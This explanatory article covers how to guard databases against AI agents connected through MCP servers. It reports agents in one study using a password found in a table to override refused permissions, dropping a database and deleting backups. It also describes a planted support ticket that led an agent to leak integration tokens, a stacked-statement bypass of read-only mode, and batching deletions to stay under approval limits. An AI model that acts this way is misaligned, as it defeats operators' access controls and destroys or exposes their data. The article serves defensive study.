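`SELECT archive_order(2)` parses into a small tree containing a SELECT, a function name and a number. The function's body is stored in the database, so the tree doesn't show whether it deletes order 2. Some built-in functions read files on the server, some hold a connection open, and some run a string as SQL. According to its makers, moat-mcp checks the tree mainly because of such functions, since a read-only transaction already stops an ordinary DROP.

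A denylist of functions would need an entry for every dangerous function in every installed extension, plus the company's own. An allowlist can be short, because most reports need little beyond sums, counts and dates. But it approves functions by name, so it would still allow an approved function after someone replaced its body. The allowlist therefore depends on controlling who may create or replace functions. None of the 23 protection rules in postgres-mcp covers the functions that a SELECT calls. The server does roll back every statement it classes as a read, which would undo a deletion made by a function, but the contents of any file the function had read would already be in the results.

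A parser can also handle a statement differently from the database engine. Every database adds to the SQL standard, and PostgreSQL's extensions include RETURNING and the use of WITH with DELETE. Greenplum is derived from PostgreSQL, but according to VMware's documentation it does not allow a write inside WITH when the outer command is also a write. The example that moves product rows is therefore valid in PostgreSQL but an error in Greenplum. This difference is harmless because Greenplum would reject the query. A statement is dangerous when the parser and the engine both accept it but interpret it differently, for instance when the parser treats text as a comment and the engine executes it.

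ProxQL and sql-guardrail both use sqlglot, a parser that covers many SQL dialects and was written independently of any database engine. ProxQL guesses the dialect if the developer doesn't name one, but a developer who knows which database the agent uses has no reason not to name it. postgres-mcp avoids most mismatches between parser and database by using PostgreSQL's own parser, packaged as a library. Its documentation claims "100% parsing fidelity", which seems fair as long as the library and the server are the same version, though the claim covers only the parse tree, not what the statement does.

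A parser may also skip text it doesn't recognise and return a plausible tree for the rest. *Dialect-Agnostic SQL Parsing via LLM-Based Segmentation* (2026) describes a partial safeguard. The system uses a language model to split a statement into parts, then compares the characters in the parts with the original to find anything missing, added or out of order. The paper describes the result as best-effort, and a language model is a poor choice of parser for a security check. But the comparison doesn't need a model, so a conventional validator could use it to reject any tree that doesn't account for the whole statement.

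A parse tree shows no more than the SQL text does about how many rows a condition covers. According to sysdesign-wiki's *Destructive-query protection*, the database hosting company PlanetScale announced a rule for its MCP server in January 2026 that forbids TRUNCATE and any UPDATE or DELETE without WHERE. MySQL has had a similar optional setting since 1998. The rule prevents the common accident of leaving out WHERE, but it still allows a condition that matches every row in the table.

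Validators can catch some conditions that match every row. sql-guardrail evaluates the constant parts of a condition and rejects any that must be true, such as `1=1`, along with comparisons of a column with itself. It does not check for conditions that are always true because of arithmetic on a column. No such method can determine whether `total < 100` matches every order, because that depends on the data at the time. HeimdaLLM's maker says static analysis can in theory prevent all unsafe queries. That is arguable for reads, where the tenant condition limits whose rows can be returned. It is false for deletions, because the parse tree is the same whether the condition matches one row or all of them.

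### Counting the rows before the commit

The database can supply the missing number. It can estimate it through EXPLAIN, but the estimate comes from statistics that may be out of date, especially after a bulk load. The documentation for sw-postgres-mcp gives the example of a planner that guesses 80 rows for a statement that really affects 40,000. The server therefore runs the real statement and takes it back. Its demonstration database has 60,000 orders, and an agent that wants to clear out the cancelled ones would cause this:

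```sql
BEGIN;
DELETE FROM orders WHERE status = 'cancelled' RETURNING *;  -- 13,200 rows
ROLLBACK;
```

The count is exact, and the orders are still there. Two default thresholds then decide what happens:

| Deletion in the demonstration database | Rows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One order, by its id | 1 | the agent may commit it |
| All orders of a test tenant | 320 | waits for a person (over 100) |
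| All cancelled orders | 13,200 | refused (over 10,000) |

For the 320 orders, the server gives the agent a token and shows a person the statement, the agent's stated reason, the number of rows and a sample of them. The approval page runs outside the agent's tools, so the agent has no tool for approving its own request. By default the token expires after 60 seconds, which leaves the person little time to review a deletion.

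To commit, the agent sends back the token with the statement and its values. The server computes a hash, a short code that changes if any character changes, and compares it with the hash from the preview. This prevents an agent from getting approval for one deletion and carrying out another. The server also checks that the statement still matches the same rows, because other users may have changed the table since the preview. postgres-mcp supports a simpler method in which the statement runs once and a small program checks the row count before the commit. The sample program in its documentation rejects any change to more than 1,000 rows, and the server then rolls the change back. This avoids a delay between preview and commit, but a person has no time to review the change.

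The preview runs the statement and then rolls it back, but the rollback does not undo every side effect. If a trigger calls an outside service, the rollback cannot undo the call. Numbers that the database assigned to new rows are not reused, which leaves harmless gaps. Dropping a table reports no affected rows, so sw-postgres-mcp sends every schema change to a person. It can preview these changes only because PostgreSQL can roll them back. On an engine that commits schema changes immediately, previewing a DROP would drop the table.

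The reported count can also be too low. When a query deletes from one table inside WITH and from another in its main part, PostgreSQL reports only the rows from the main part. A limit based on that count would miss the other rows, so it is worth combining the limit with a check of the parse tree that refuses writes inside WITH. The count also excludes rows that the database deletes from other tables by cascade, such as the items of a deleted order.

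A row count measures how many rows a statement affects, but not whether they are the right ones. Deleting Costa's order instead of Brandt's affects one row and passes. sw-postgres-mcp also checks each call separately. An agent whose deletion of 13,200 orders fails is expected to narrow the statement, and it could then delete them in 132 batches of 100, each within the limit that needs no approval. A running total for each table would stop the second batch, and it could be computed from the server's audit log, which already records how many rows each call committed.

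## The Postgres server whose read-only mode could be ended by its input

Anthropic, which created MCP, published a reference server for PostgreSQL in November 2024. It let an agent list the tables, inspect their structure and submit any SQL through a tool called `query`. The server ran each query inside a read-only transaction and relied on the database engine to reject writes, with no word list or parser to screen the SQL first.

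This closes many of the gaps that parsing leaves, because the engine refuses the operation itself, however the statement is written. A DELETE under WITH fails, and so does one that a function runs or that the database assembles from strings. According to PostgreSQL's *SET TRANSACTION*, a read-only transaction disallows INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE and MERGE on all but temporary tables. It also disallows TRUNCATE, changes to permissions, and every CREATE, ALTER and DROP. If an agent tried to drop the shop's table, the engine would receive this:

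```sql
BEGIN TRANSACTION READ ONLY;  -- from the server
DROP TABLE orders;            -- from the agent
-- ERROR: cannot execute DROP TABLE in a read-only transaction
ROLLBACK;                     -- from the server
```

### A second statement in the same string

Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) describes how input could end the server's read-only mode. The server passed the agent's text to its database driver, which accepts several statements in one string, separated by semicolons. A statement that ended the transaction also ended the read-only mode, so the engine ran the remaining statements with the account's full permissions. In Datadog's demonstration, those statements removed every table.

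The driver and the engine both worked as documented. PostgreSQL's *Message Flow* explains that when a string closes the open transaction, the engine runs any later statements in a new, implicit transaction and commits it at the end of the string unless there was an error. The new transaction uses the session's default mode, which is normally read-write. By the time the server sent its ROLLBACK, the tables were gone, and the engine only returned a warning that no transaction was in progress.

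Datadog calls the flaw SQL injection. The term fits even though the server exists to run arbitrary SQL, because the server placed the agent's text between two fixed statements of its own, a BEGIN and a ROLLBACK. As in the classic web attack, the inserted text could change what the fixed statements did.

The read-only mode still protected against ordinary accidents. When a model sends a DELETE by mistake, the engine rejects it, even if the model wraps it in its own BEGIN and COMMIT. The extra BEGIN doesn't end the first transaction, and the engine stops at the failed DELETE before it reaches the COMMIT. To get past the protection, the input has to end the transaction before writing, which is unlikely by chance. In Datadog's example, a chatbot user claims to be preparing a migration and asks the agent to run a query exactly as given. A prompt injection in the data could make the same request.

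A validator that accepts only one statement at a time, as sql-guardrail does, would have caught this easily.

### One statement per call, on a fresh connection

Datadog's patch makes two changes. The first is to send the agent's SQL as a prepared statement, because the message that creates one can contain only a single SQL statement. According to PostgreSQL's documentation, the engine reports a syntax error if there are more. Applications normally use prepared statements to keep a query separate from its values, but the patch supplies no values. With the node-postgres driver, a developer only has to name the query to make it a prepared statement.

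The engine's own parser therefore counts the statements, so a semicolon inside a quoted delivery note doesn't cause a false alarm. An agent can still send a single statement that ends the transaction, but nothing runs after it, and the next call starts a new read-only transaction. PostgreSQL also rejects a COMMIT inside a DO block when the block runs within an open transaction, so an agent can't use one to end the transaction and then run another command in the same statement.

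Developers who copy the patch to another language should test this behaviour, because drivers differ. A commenter on GitHub notes that PostgreSQL's Java driver can split a string at its semicolons and send the parts as separate commands. The engine would then accept every statement, because each would arrive in its own message.

The second change destroys the database connection after each call. The original server kept a pool of open connections, and successive calls could share one, even calls from different users. Some connection settings, such as the time limit for a statement, can outlast a transaction.

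Least privilege alone does not protect those settings, because even a restricted account can change many settings of its own session. In a second demonstration, the input ended the transaction and then set the time limit to one millisecond. Later queries on that connection, including those from other users, failed if they took any longer. By default, node-postgres discards a connection after ten idle seconds, so the bad setting would last longest on a busy service. Datadog Security Labs still recommends a restricted account, since an account that may not drop tables can't do so outside the transaction either.

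A changed setting can also remove a safeguard. The documentation for SQLGuard describes a request that set the time limit to zero, which disabled it for everyone who used the connection afterwards. The request didn't have to end a transaction early, because a setting changed inside a transaction survives if the transaction commits. SQLGuard now ends every query with DISCARD ALL, a command that resets the session but keeps the connection open, so it doesn't need a new connection for each call. Datadog's patch does need one, both to reset the session and because it gives every prepared statement the same name, which PostgreSQL won't reuse until the session ends or the program closes the earlier statement.

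### Six months to a fix, and no release

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2024 | Anthropic releases the server with the flaw |
| 27 November 2024 | A researcher reports the flaw through HackerOne, a platform for vulnerability reports |
| 1 April 2025 | A Datadog engineer, unaware of the earlier report, submits another with a patch |
| 9 April 2025 | Zed Industries applies the patch to its own version of the server and releases it |
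| 29 May 2025 | Anthropic fixes its source code and archives the server |
| 10 July 2025 | Anthropic deprecates the server |
| 21 August 2025 | Datadog publishes its findings |

Anthropic fixed the source code six months after the first report but did not release a corrected package. It archived the server along with others that it judged not ready for production. When Datadog published its findings, the JavaScript package registry npm still offered the vulnerable version. Developers were downloading it 21,000 times a week, and the Docker version another 1,000 times.

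Those figures overstate the number of users, because automated builds can download the same package repeatedly. They also don't show how many of the database accounts had write access. Even so, people clearly kept installing the server after it was archived. One likely reason is that it was easy to find. An undated post on DEV Community describes it as the first Google result for "postgres mcp server". Datadog advises against using the server with any database where writes must be impossible, and recommends the version from Zed Industries to anyone who can't switch to another server.

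### Read-only modes and read-only accounts

Some developers set read-only mode once for the whole connection instead of opening a read-only transaction in each call. *SQL Query Engine* (Ijaz, 2026) describes a system that answers plain-language questions from a PostgreSQL database and sets the mode through its driver as soon as it connects. Ijaz calls this a "hard boundary" and argues that it is more reliable than instructions in a prompt. That is true when a model writes a DELETE by mistake, but the evaluation measured accuracy, speed and memory use on ordinary questions, so it provides no evidence about input designed to change the mode.

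Setting read-only mode as a session default is a weak barrier to such input. According to PostgreSQL, one statement can override the default for a single transaction, and another can change it for all later transactions in the session. Allowing only one statement per call therefore doesn't make the default safe if calls share a connection, because one call could turn off read-only mode and the next could write.

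Permissions are harder to get round, because an account can't grant itself rights it lacks. AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) calls a dedicated account with minimal privileges the strongest control. For an agent that only reads, AWS recommends permission to connect and run SELECT on the schemas it needs, with read-only transactions forced at the account level. A session can override that setting if it is only an ordinary account default. Replit's approach of giving the agent a read-only copy goes further. If the copy is a standby server that PostgreSQL keeps in step with the live database, it refuses writes whatever the session's settings.

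AWS gave this advice in September 2026 after finding a flaw in its own PostgreSQL MCP server. The server's read-only mode relied on an incomplete denylist, so SQL planted in content could modify data when a legitimate user interacted with the server. Five days later, AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) disclosed a more serious flaw in the same component. Planted input could run operating-system commands on the machine hosting the database if the server's account was a superuser or had a specific right to run programs. A minimal account would have prevented this even with the faulty denylist. Version 1.1.7 fixes both flaws.

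Permissions also have a gap, so they are worth combining with a read-only transaction. PostgreSQL allows a function to run with its owner's rights instead of the caller's. If someone had created `archive_order` that way, an account limited to SELECT on the shop's tables might still be able to call it and delete an order. Inside a read-only transaction, the same call would fail.

### Constraints when the agent must write

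An agent that changes orders can't work in read-only mode, but the engine can still reject some of its mistakes. An integrity constraint is a rule about the data that the engine checks on every write. The shop could require every total to be positive and every status to be one of a few permitted words.

A foreign key, which requires rows in one table to refer to existing rows in another, can also stop some deletions. If the shop has a table of order items that refers to `orders` through a foreign key that doesn't cascade deletions, `DELETE FROM orders` fails while any order still has items.

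Kalumin and Deshpande (2026), in *When the Application Layer Is Disposable*, argue that such rules belong in the database because agents increasingly bypass the application code that used to enforce them. They tested whether models would enforce the rules instead. They chose six rules that their test schema did not declare, such as a limit of five students per adviser, and wrote an insert or update task for each. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra each wrote SQL for every task five times, first without being told the rules. None of these 60 answers contained any check.

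When the prompt stated all six rules, the models wrote more checks, but often poor ones:

- 40 answers added a condition that made a forbidden write do nothing. The database would report no error, so the caller would have to notice that no rows had changed.
- 15 checked the rule first and raised an error if the write would break it. Without suitable locking, two sessions can each count four students and each add a fifth.
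- 4 had no check, and 1 was empty.

The researchers inspected the SQL without running it, and six tasks are too few to give a reliable failure rate. The models also had no way to know some of the rules, which makes the first result less surprising. But agents are often in the same position when the rules exist only in application code, and the second result suggests that adding the rules to the prompt is a poor substitute for enforcing them.

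Most databases can enforce uniqueness, references between tables and conditions on a single row, but not a limit on students per adviser, which requires counting rows. Kalumin and Deshpande built a PostgreSQL extension that efficiently enforces some of the rules that most databases can't. The prototype works only if every write goes through its functions, so it would not stop an agent that sends SQL directly.

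Constraints also can't detect destruction that leaves valid data behind. An UPDATE that marks every order as "paid" passes because "paid" is a permitted status. If no other table refers to `orders`, deleting all its rows also passes, because an empty table satisfies all of the shop's constraints.

### What read-only access leaves open

Read-only access does not prevent an agent from reading data it should not see. A SELECT that returns another shop's customers changes nothing, so a read-only transaction allows it. VulnCheck's *Postgres MCP Pro 0.3.0 Restricted-Mode Bypass via FROM-Clause Function* describes a flaw in another server that let queries read arbitrary files even in restricted mode. The advisory rates the flaw critical, at 9.2 out of 10, with high impact on the confidentiality of the server's data and none on its integrity.

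Read-only access removes one route for exfiltration, since the agent can't copy secrets into a table that an attacker can read. Willison (2025) acknowledges this benefit in *6th July 2025*, a post about Supabase's MCP server, but still describes an "enormous risk" in connecting even a read-only server to a database.

Permissions can reduce that risk if they also limit what the account can read. In PostgreSQL, an administrator can grant SELECT on particular tables or columns and use row-level security to restrict an account to one shop's rows. AWS warns that superusers bypass row-level security and can read the catalogs that store credentials, so read-only mode doesn't protect that data from a superuser connection. Ijaz's system returns at most 50 rows per query by default, but an agent could collect a larger table over several calls. Even a well-restricted account must be able to read the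 data its task needs, and the database can't control where the agent sends that data.

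## A support ticket that leaked a database through ordinary queries

In mid-2025 General Analysis, a firm that looks for security flaws in AI systems, demonstrated how a customer could get secrets out of a company's database by filing a support ticket. The firm set up the database and planted the ticket itself. The demonstration used the MCP server published by Supabase, a company that hosts PostgreSQL databases. According to Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), nobody has reported a customer losing data through that server. That is some reassurance, but such a leak would be hard to notice because the logs would contain only routine queries.

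In the scenario, a developer works in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and asks the agent to list the latest support tickets. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, quotes from the planted ticket. Its text instructs the agent to read the table `integration_tokens` and post everything in it as a new message in the same ticket. With some details filled in for illustration, the agent's SQL would be roughly:

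```sql
SELECT * FROM support_messages ORDER BY created_at DESC LIMIT 20;
SELECT * FROM integration_tokens;
INSERT INTO support_messages (ticket_id, body) VALUES (318, '…');
```

The dots stand for the tokens. The customer then opens the ticket and reads them.

All three statements are valid, and none contains a destructive word or alters an existing row. A parser would find two plain reads and an insert of one row, far below the row limits in sw-postgres-mcp. Support software routinely lists tickets and replies to them. The read of `integration_tokens` is more suspicious, but a screen could detect that only if it had a record of what the table holds. The harm comes from the model copying the result of that read into the text of the INSERT. This happens in the model's context, where no SQL screen can inspect it, and the tokens appear in the INSERT as a quoted string. A pattern for credentials,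 like the one in AEGIS, might recognise some of them by their format.

Row-level security didn't help either, because the agent connected through an account called `service_role`, which is exempt from those rules. Supabase correctly objects that MCP does not bypass row-level security. The exemption comes from the account, and the database engine still enforces the rules on every account they apply to.

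### Three conditions for a leak

Willison calls this kind of attack a "lethal trifecta" because it needs an agent that can read private data, takes in text that an outsider may have written, and can send data out. Users usually create this combination by connecting several MCP servers to one agent. Supabase's server can provide all three by itself, since one database may hold the tokens, the customers' messages and the ticket page that customers read.

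A designer can stop the attack, however the attacker words it, by removing any one of the conditions. Which one to remove depends on the agent's job. An agent that answers tickets has to read customers' text and write replies, so it should have no access to secrets. An agent that analyses revenue needs private data but can probably do without the free-text columns. The conditions don't cover a malicious user, who can ask for the data directly without planting any text.

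Supabase restates the conditions in what it calls technical terms: a model that interprets natural language, autonomous tool calls, and access to private data. Nearly every database agent meets all three. The list also omits text from an outsider, so it is less useful to a developer deciding which condition to remove.

### Supabase's answers

Supabase's documentation already recommended read-only mode when Willison wrote. According to *supabase mcp*, a directory's copy of the server's description, this mode runs SQL as a read-only PostgreSQL user and disables every other tool that makes changes. One of those tools, `deploy_edge_function`, puts code on Supabase's servers, and that code could send data anywhere. Read-only mode would have blocked the INSERT, but the agent could still have read the tokens, and an agent in a code editor often has other ways to send data out, such as a shell or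 a second MCP server. Supabase describes prompt injection as the main concern even in read-only mode.

Two other settings limit what the agent can access. Project-scoped mode restricts it to a single project, but the tickets and the tokens were in the same project. Feature groups let the developer switch off sets of tools, but the attack needed only the tool that runs SQL, and an agent can hardly work with a database without it.

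Supabase also recommends keeping manual approval on, despite the fatigue it causes, and making sure the user can see the whole call before approving it, because an attacker can push the important part of a long call off screen. A developer who reads the whole INSERT would probably spot the tokens, but might miss them if they see only "add message to ticket 318".

Inside the server, Supabase wrapped query results in warnings telling the model not to follow instructions in the results. It tested the warnings on less capable models, which are more vulnerable to prompt injection, and experimented with classifiers to detect dangerous content. Supabase reports that these measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it, and gives no figures.

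Supabase's firmest advice is never to connect an agent to production data. A test database filled with invented tokens has nothing sensitive to leak, but one copied from production does unless it has been anonymised. Supabase admits that many of its users have no separate test database and build alone, with an AI agent, directly on production.

Supabase suggests a design called CaMeL for developers who run the model as well as the database. One model plans the work and calls the tools without reading untrusted text, and another reads the text but has no tools. The planted ticket would then reach only the model that can't act on it. Supabase was also planning access tokens with permissions for particular tools and data. These tokens would address the cause more directly, because an agent listing tickets doesn't need an account that can read `integration_tokens`.

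### Signals of a leak

To catch a leak like this, a screen has to record more than the verb in each statement.

- Some tables and columns are sensitive whatever the query does with them. The owner has to list them, and a parser can then find every query that touches them, including a `SELECT *`. The list will miss a password that a customer has typed into a delivery note.
- A sensitive read followed by a write to somewhere outsiders can see is the pattern in the demonstration. The screen needs a memory of the session and a list of such places. It can search the write for values it has just returned, but a model can also summarise or re-encode them, so it is safer to hold every write to a public place after a sensitive read.
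- A bulk result is suspicious if the task is small. Nobody needs 60,000 orders to answer one customer. But a table of tokens may have only five rows, and they may be worth more than all the orders.
- Some functions and commands send data out without writing to any table. Examples are COPY to a file, functions that connect to another server, and separate tools for email or web requests. An allowlist of functions covers those inside the database, and the other tools need their own screen.

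The last two signals would have missed the demonstration. The first would have caught it before the tokens reached the model, which is better than acting only on the INSERT, because a screen that does that also has to cover every other way the tokens could leave. A session rule could hold any sensitive read that comes after customer-written text, but for a support agent that would be nearly every sensitive read, so it makes more sense to remove the agent's permission to read sensitive data.

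### Policies on what a query may combine

An account with permission to read a table can still combine or release the data in ways the owner forbids. *Data Flow Control* (Summers, 2026) describes policies for such cases. Its main example is an agent that turns credit-card receipts into tax-deductible expenses. The agent may release receipt data only in figures that combine several users, every expense must come from a real receipt, and no more than half the cost of a meal may count as a business expense.

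A policy names one or more source tables, sometimes a destination table (the sink), a condition that each output row must meet, and what to do with a row that fails. For the shop, a policy that every released figure must cover more than one customer would be:

```
SOURCE orders
CONSTRAINT COUNT(distinct orders.customer) > 1
ON FAIL REMOVE
```

REMOVE drops the failing row, and the alternative, KILL, cancels the query. Suppose the agent asks for total sales by status. Without a policy it would get two rows, 40 for paid orders and 115 for open ones, and the 40 is Abbott's alone. A program called Passant rewrites the query before the engine runs it. For this query, the effect is the same as:

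```sql
SELECT status, SUM(total) FROM orders
GROUP BY status
HAVING COUNT(DISTINCT customer) > 1
```

The agent gets only the 115. If it asks for the orders themselves, it gets nothing, because each row comes from a single customer. The condition applies to each output row's provenance, meaning the input rows that produced it, so it doesn't depend on how the agent phrases the query or how the engine runs it.

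Recording full provenance can make a query up to 10,000 times slower. Passant computes only the counts or sums that the policy needs, while the query runs. On TPC-H, a standard set of business queries, it added almost no running time on average across five database engines, although one query was clearly slower. No row violated the test policy. Summers expects this case to add the most time, since removing rows saves work later.

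Another experiment sent 1,000 updates to a table whose rows may only move between certain states. Of these updates, 30% were illegal, but none were designed to evade screening. Passant and GPT-5.2 both classified every update correctly, and Passant was about 100 times faster.

A policy for the support-ticket case could name `integration_tokens` as the source and `support_messages` as the sink, with a condition that always fails. This would stop a single statement that copies from one table to the other. But the agent read the tokens in one query and wrote them in another. A policy applies only to a query that reads its source, and the INSERT reads no table, so the policy would miss it. The language's REQUIRED keyword rejects a write unless it derives from a named table. Using it would stop the INSERT, but it would also stop every ordinary reply the agent composed. Summers leaves policies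 that follow data across several queries to future work.

He also suggests excluding rows written by outsiders from any query result that will go into a prompt. That would have stopped the injection, but it would also have stopped the developer from listing the tickets.

Passant handles only queries in which adding input rows can never remove an output row, which excludes, for example, a search for customers who have no orders. The policies also need testing like any other code. Summers prints one that uses a language model to recognise meals, but its condition is reversed, so it would allow a meal at full cost and reject other expenses above half their cost.

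### Permission for each use of a column

Miyamoto, Xin and Yamana (2026), in *Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL*, apply the policy while the model is still writing the query. Their policy gives each column one of four labels, which determine where it may appear:

| Label | In the output | In a condition or join | Inside COUNT, SUM or AVG |
|---|---|---|---|
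| Public | yes | yes | yes |
| Condition only | no | yes | no |
| Aggregate only | no | no | yes |
| Hidden | no | no | no |

If `salary` is "aggregate only", a query may return the average salary but not individual salaries. A policy that can only hide or show whole columns would have to refuse both or allow both.

A language model scores every possible next token before it writes one. The system, PCC-SQL, tracks which part of the query the model has reached. When a column name comes next, PCC-SQL sets the scores of the forbidden columns to minus infinity, so the model can't choose them. If no permitted column is left, the system refuses the request.

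The researchers tested three open models on three benchmarks, and PCC-SQL produced no query that broke the policy. These are some of the results on one benchmark of 1,034 questions:

| Method and model | Broke the policy | Complied and ran | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy in the prompt, Qwen 7B | 30.7% | 50.1% | 58.8% |
| Policy in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.4% | 58.2% | 69.4% |
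| Same, with up to three retries | 0.5% | 68.4% | 76.9% |
| PCC-SQL, Qwen 7B | 0% | 88.7% | 47.2% |
| PCC-SQL, Qwen 32B | 0% | 80.6% | 48.2% |

The last column covers only the 684 questions whose standard answer complies with the policy. PCC-SQL got fewer than half of those right, and on a harder benchmark the 32B model got 18.2% right. For the other 350 questions, the standard answer would break the policy, and any compliant query that ran counted as a success. The 88.7% is therefore the share of questions that produced a permitted, working query, and many of those queries answered a different question from the one asked. When a user asks for each salary and gets an average, the system should at least tell them that the answer is an average.

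PCC-SQL needs direct access to the model's scores, so the researchers could not run it on the Claude models. An organisation that uses a commercial model could check the finished query against the same four labels with a parser. If it refused every query still in violation after the retries, it should also reach 0% by this measure, so the advantage of PCC-SQL is the number of questions that still get a compliant query.

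The 0% also doesn't count individual values inferred from compliant queries, because Miyamoto and colleagues exclude such inferences from their definition of safety. Suppose the shop labels `customer` public and `total` aggregate only. The query `SELECT AVG(total) FROM orders WHERE customer = 'Costa'` complies, but it returns 90, the total of Costa's only order. Summers's policy on the number of customers would remove that row, so the two methods are worth combining.

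### Two permitted totals and one taxpayer

Both methods judge one query at a time, and neither would notice a secret that emerges from several, as Costa's spending did from two permitted sums. A minimum size for the groups in a total makes this harder but doesn't prevent it. Wang and colleagues give the example of a tax office whose northern region has a single taxpayer. Suppose there are 40 taxpayers in the south and 35 in the east, and the database refuses any total that covers fewer than ten people. A user asks for two totals:

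| Total requested | People covered | Tax |
|---|---|---|
| All regions | 76 | 912,400 |
| All regions except the north | 75 | 893,900 |

The database answers both. The difference, 18,500, is what the northern taxpayer paid, although a direct request for the northern total would have failed.

A screen that stores past queries could refuse any total whose group differs from an earlier one by fewer than ten people, which would catch this pair. But the user could instead ask for the totals for all regions (912,400), the south alone (502,300) and the east alone (391,600). Any two of these groups differ by at least 36 people, yet 912,400 − 502,300 − 391,600 is again 18,500. For plain sums, a program can use linear algebra to check whether the answers so far reveal any one person's figure, provided it stores who was in every group. The check becomes much harder when the answers include maximums,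 or when the user already knows some of the figures. Repeating a query can also leak data, because if a single taxpayer joins the register between two runs, the total changes by that person's tax.

An agent makes this easier because the user doesn't have to work out the queries. Wang and colleagues include attacks in which the user states one broad objective, and the agent plans the permitted queries and combines the answers. They list three controls that would make such attacks harder: a minimum group size, a limit on the number of queries, and differential privacy, which adds random noise to the answers. The noise hides one person's tax when someone subtracts one large total from another, but it also makes both totals inexact. That may be acceptable in a published report, but it makes the totals useless for reconciling accounts.

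*SAFENLIDB* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well conventional checks recognise leaks of this kind. Its examples include a school database where nobody is allowed to find out which students have a learning disability. In what the paper calls a complement query, a user could ask for all students and then for those without a learning disability. The names missing from the second list are the protected ones. The researchers tried a static check of the SQL's syntax and a check that monitors execution. They gave both the correct SQL for each question, so that errors in writing the SQL would not affect the checks' results.

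On an existing benchmark of 932 cases, the static check correctly classified 37.1% as safe or unsafe and the execution check 40.8%, both worse than the roughly 50% expected from random guessing. On the researchers' own benchmark of 540 cases, the reported figures were 60.2% and 58.2% respectively. The results by type are more informative, partly because the static check's overall score doesn't fit its scores by type, which were all at least 60.1% and mostly above 70%. The static check caught 88% of the complement queries but wrongly flagged about 40% of the safe cases. The execution check wrongly flagged only 12.5% of the safe cases, but it caught just 36% of the complement queries and 3.3% of the attacks that infer a value from totals or averages.

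The researchers' own system, a small language model trained to consider earlier queries as well as the current one, judged 64.4% of cases correctly on one benchmark and 84.6% on the other. They generated the second benchmark with the same method as the training data.

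## Configuration that exposes secrets or redirects data

An agent can lose a company's data without sending a single suspicious query, because configuration holds both the keys to the database and the addresses that data goes to. A connection string has both in one line:

```
postgres://shop_agent:PASSWORD@db.shop.example/shop
```

Anyone who reads this line can log in as `shop_agent`, and changing the host makes the program try to log in to a different server and then send its queries there. Developers often keep such lines in an environment file, usually named `.env`, which a program loads when it starts. A screen built to detect attempts to read configuration can completely miss attempts to change it, and vice versa.

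### A password in a table the agent could read

In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) planted a superuser's name and password in an ordinary application table. They then gave AI agents with least-privilege accounts routine jobs on a synthetic shop's data.

| Step | Trials |
|---|---|
| Agent worked with a restricted account | 4,032 |
| Agent queried the table | 384 |
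| The password appeared in a result | 106 |
| Agent used the password | 24 |

In 18 of the 24 trials, the agent used the password to make a schema change that the database had just rejected. The user had asked for a new currency field on the orders, which the restricted account did not have permission to add. The agent looked through the tables, found the password and added the field as superuser, using authority the operator had deliberately withheld. In two of the other uses, agents permanently destroyed data. One dropped a whole MongoDB database, and another deleted the backup copy of the orders in OpenSearch.

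The 24 uses are 0.6% of all trials but 23% of the trials in which an agent saw the password. The second figure is more useful to an operator who has left a password where an agent can read it. It comes almost entirely from two models. Qwen3.5-9B used the password in 20 of the 70 trials in which it saw it, and Gemma-4-12B in 4 of 34. All the models were small, so the rates may not apply to the larger models that companies usually deploy.

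The researchers also counted these uses only after seeing their first results. Their planned test was a single task in which the agent had to remove a table it had no permission to drop. The agents never used the password in the 288 trials, but this is not evidence of restraint because they never saw it. In 127 of those trials, they guessed at administrator accounts such as `admin` and `root`, and the databases refused every guess. An operator could detect this guessing with a simple alarm on failed logins.

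Least privilege worked as designed here, since the databases refused the agent's own account each time, but the planted password gave access to a different account. The researchers also tested a denylist of SQL commands, but it had no rule about the change of account. It blocked a DROP run with the found password because of the word DROP. Kaya and colleagues advise operators to keep credentials out of anything the agent can read. The agent that deleted PocketOS's data had also found its token in an unrelated file. It would also help if the tool gave the agent no way to choose an account. The agents in the study could evidently log in under another name, but an MCP server that holds the connection itself doesn't need to offer that.

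### A project file that redirected the key

A project can include a settings file for Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line coding agent, so that everyone who copies the project works with the same settings. Anyone who can commit to the project can therefore change those settings for everyone else. *Caught in the Hook*, by Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) of the security firm Check Point, disclosed three flaws that resulted from this. Anthropic had patched all three before the paper was published.

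The flaw CVE-2026-21852 involved `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`, which sets which server receives Claude Code's model requests, normally Anthropic's. Every request carries the user's API key, the secret that identifies the paying account. When a user opened a project, Claude Code read the project's settings and began sending requests before the user had answered the dialog asking whether to trust the folder. An attacker could therefore publish a project whose settings pointed to the attacker's server, and obtain the API key of a user who downloaded the project and started Claude Code in it.

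A screen on tool calls would have had nothing to examine, because no model had proposed anything. The program was simply following its configuration.

With Anthropic's fix, Claude Code sends no requests until the user has confirmed the dialog. MITRE's *Claude Code Leaks Data via Malicious Environment Configuration Before Trust Confirmation* (2026), the official record of the flaw, lists versions before 2.0.65 as vulnerable. Donenfeld and Vanunu date the fix to 28 December 2025, two months after their report, while The Hacker News (2026) puts it in January. When the record appeared on 21 January, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no known exploitation.

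The record rates the flaw at 5.3 out of 10, with a low impact on confidentiality. That score looks too low for a team, because keys can belong to a shared workspace. Donenfeld and Vanunu showed that one stolen key gave them read and write access to files other developers had uploaded to the workspace. A thief could also delete those files or run up charges on the account.

The fix also leaves the decision to the user. Once they accept the dialog, the setting presumably takes effect, since companies have good reasons to route requests through their own servers. A user who accepts such dialogs out of habit would still send the key to whatever server the file specifies.

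The other two flaws let a project run commands on the user's machine. One involved hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points. They ran without a separate confirmation, and Anthropic responded with a clearer warning. The other involved two settings that approved a project's MCP servers in advance, so their start-up commands ran before the user could read the dialog. Anthropic now requires the user's approval regardless of those settings.

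### Comparing the settings before and after an edit

These settings are hard to catch with a list of text patterns, because a web address, a server's name and the word `true` are all normal in a configuration file. A program can instead check what changed by parsing the old and new versions into names and values and comparing them, which ignores differences in layout and order. It can then apply a rule to each changed setting based on what the setting controls.

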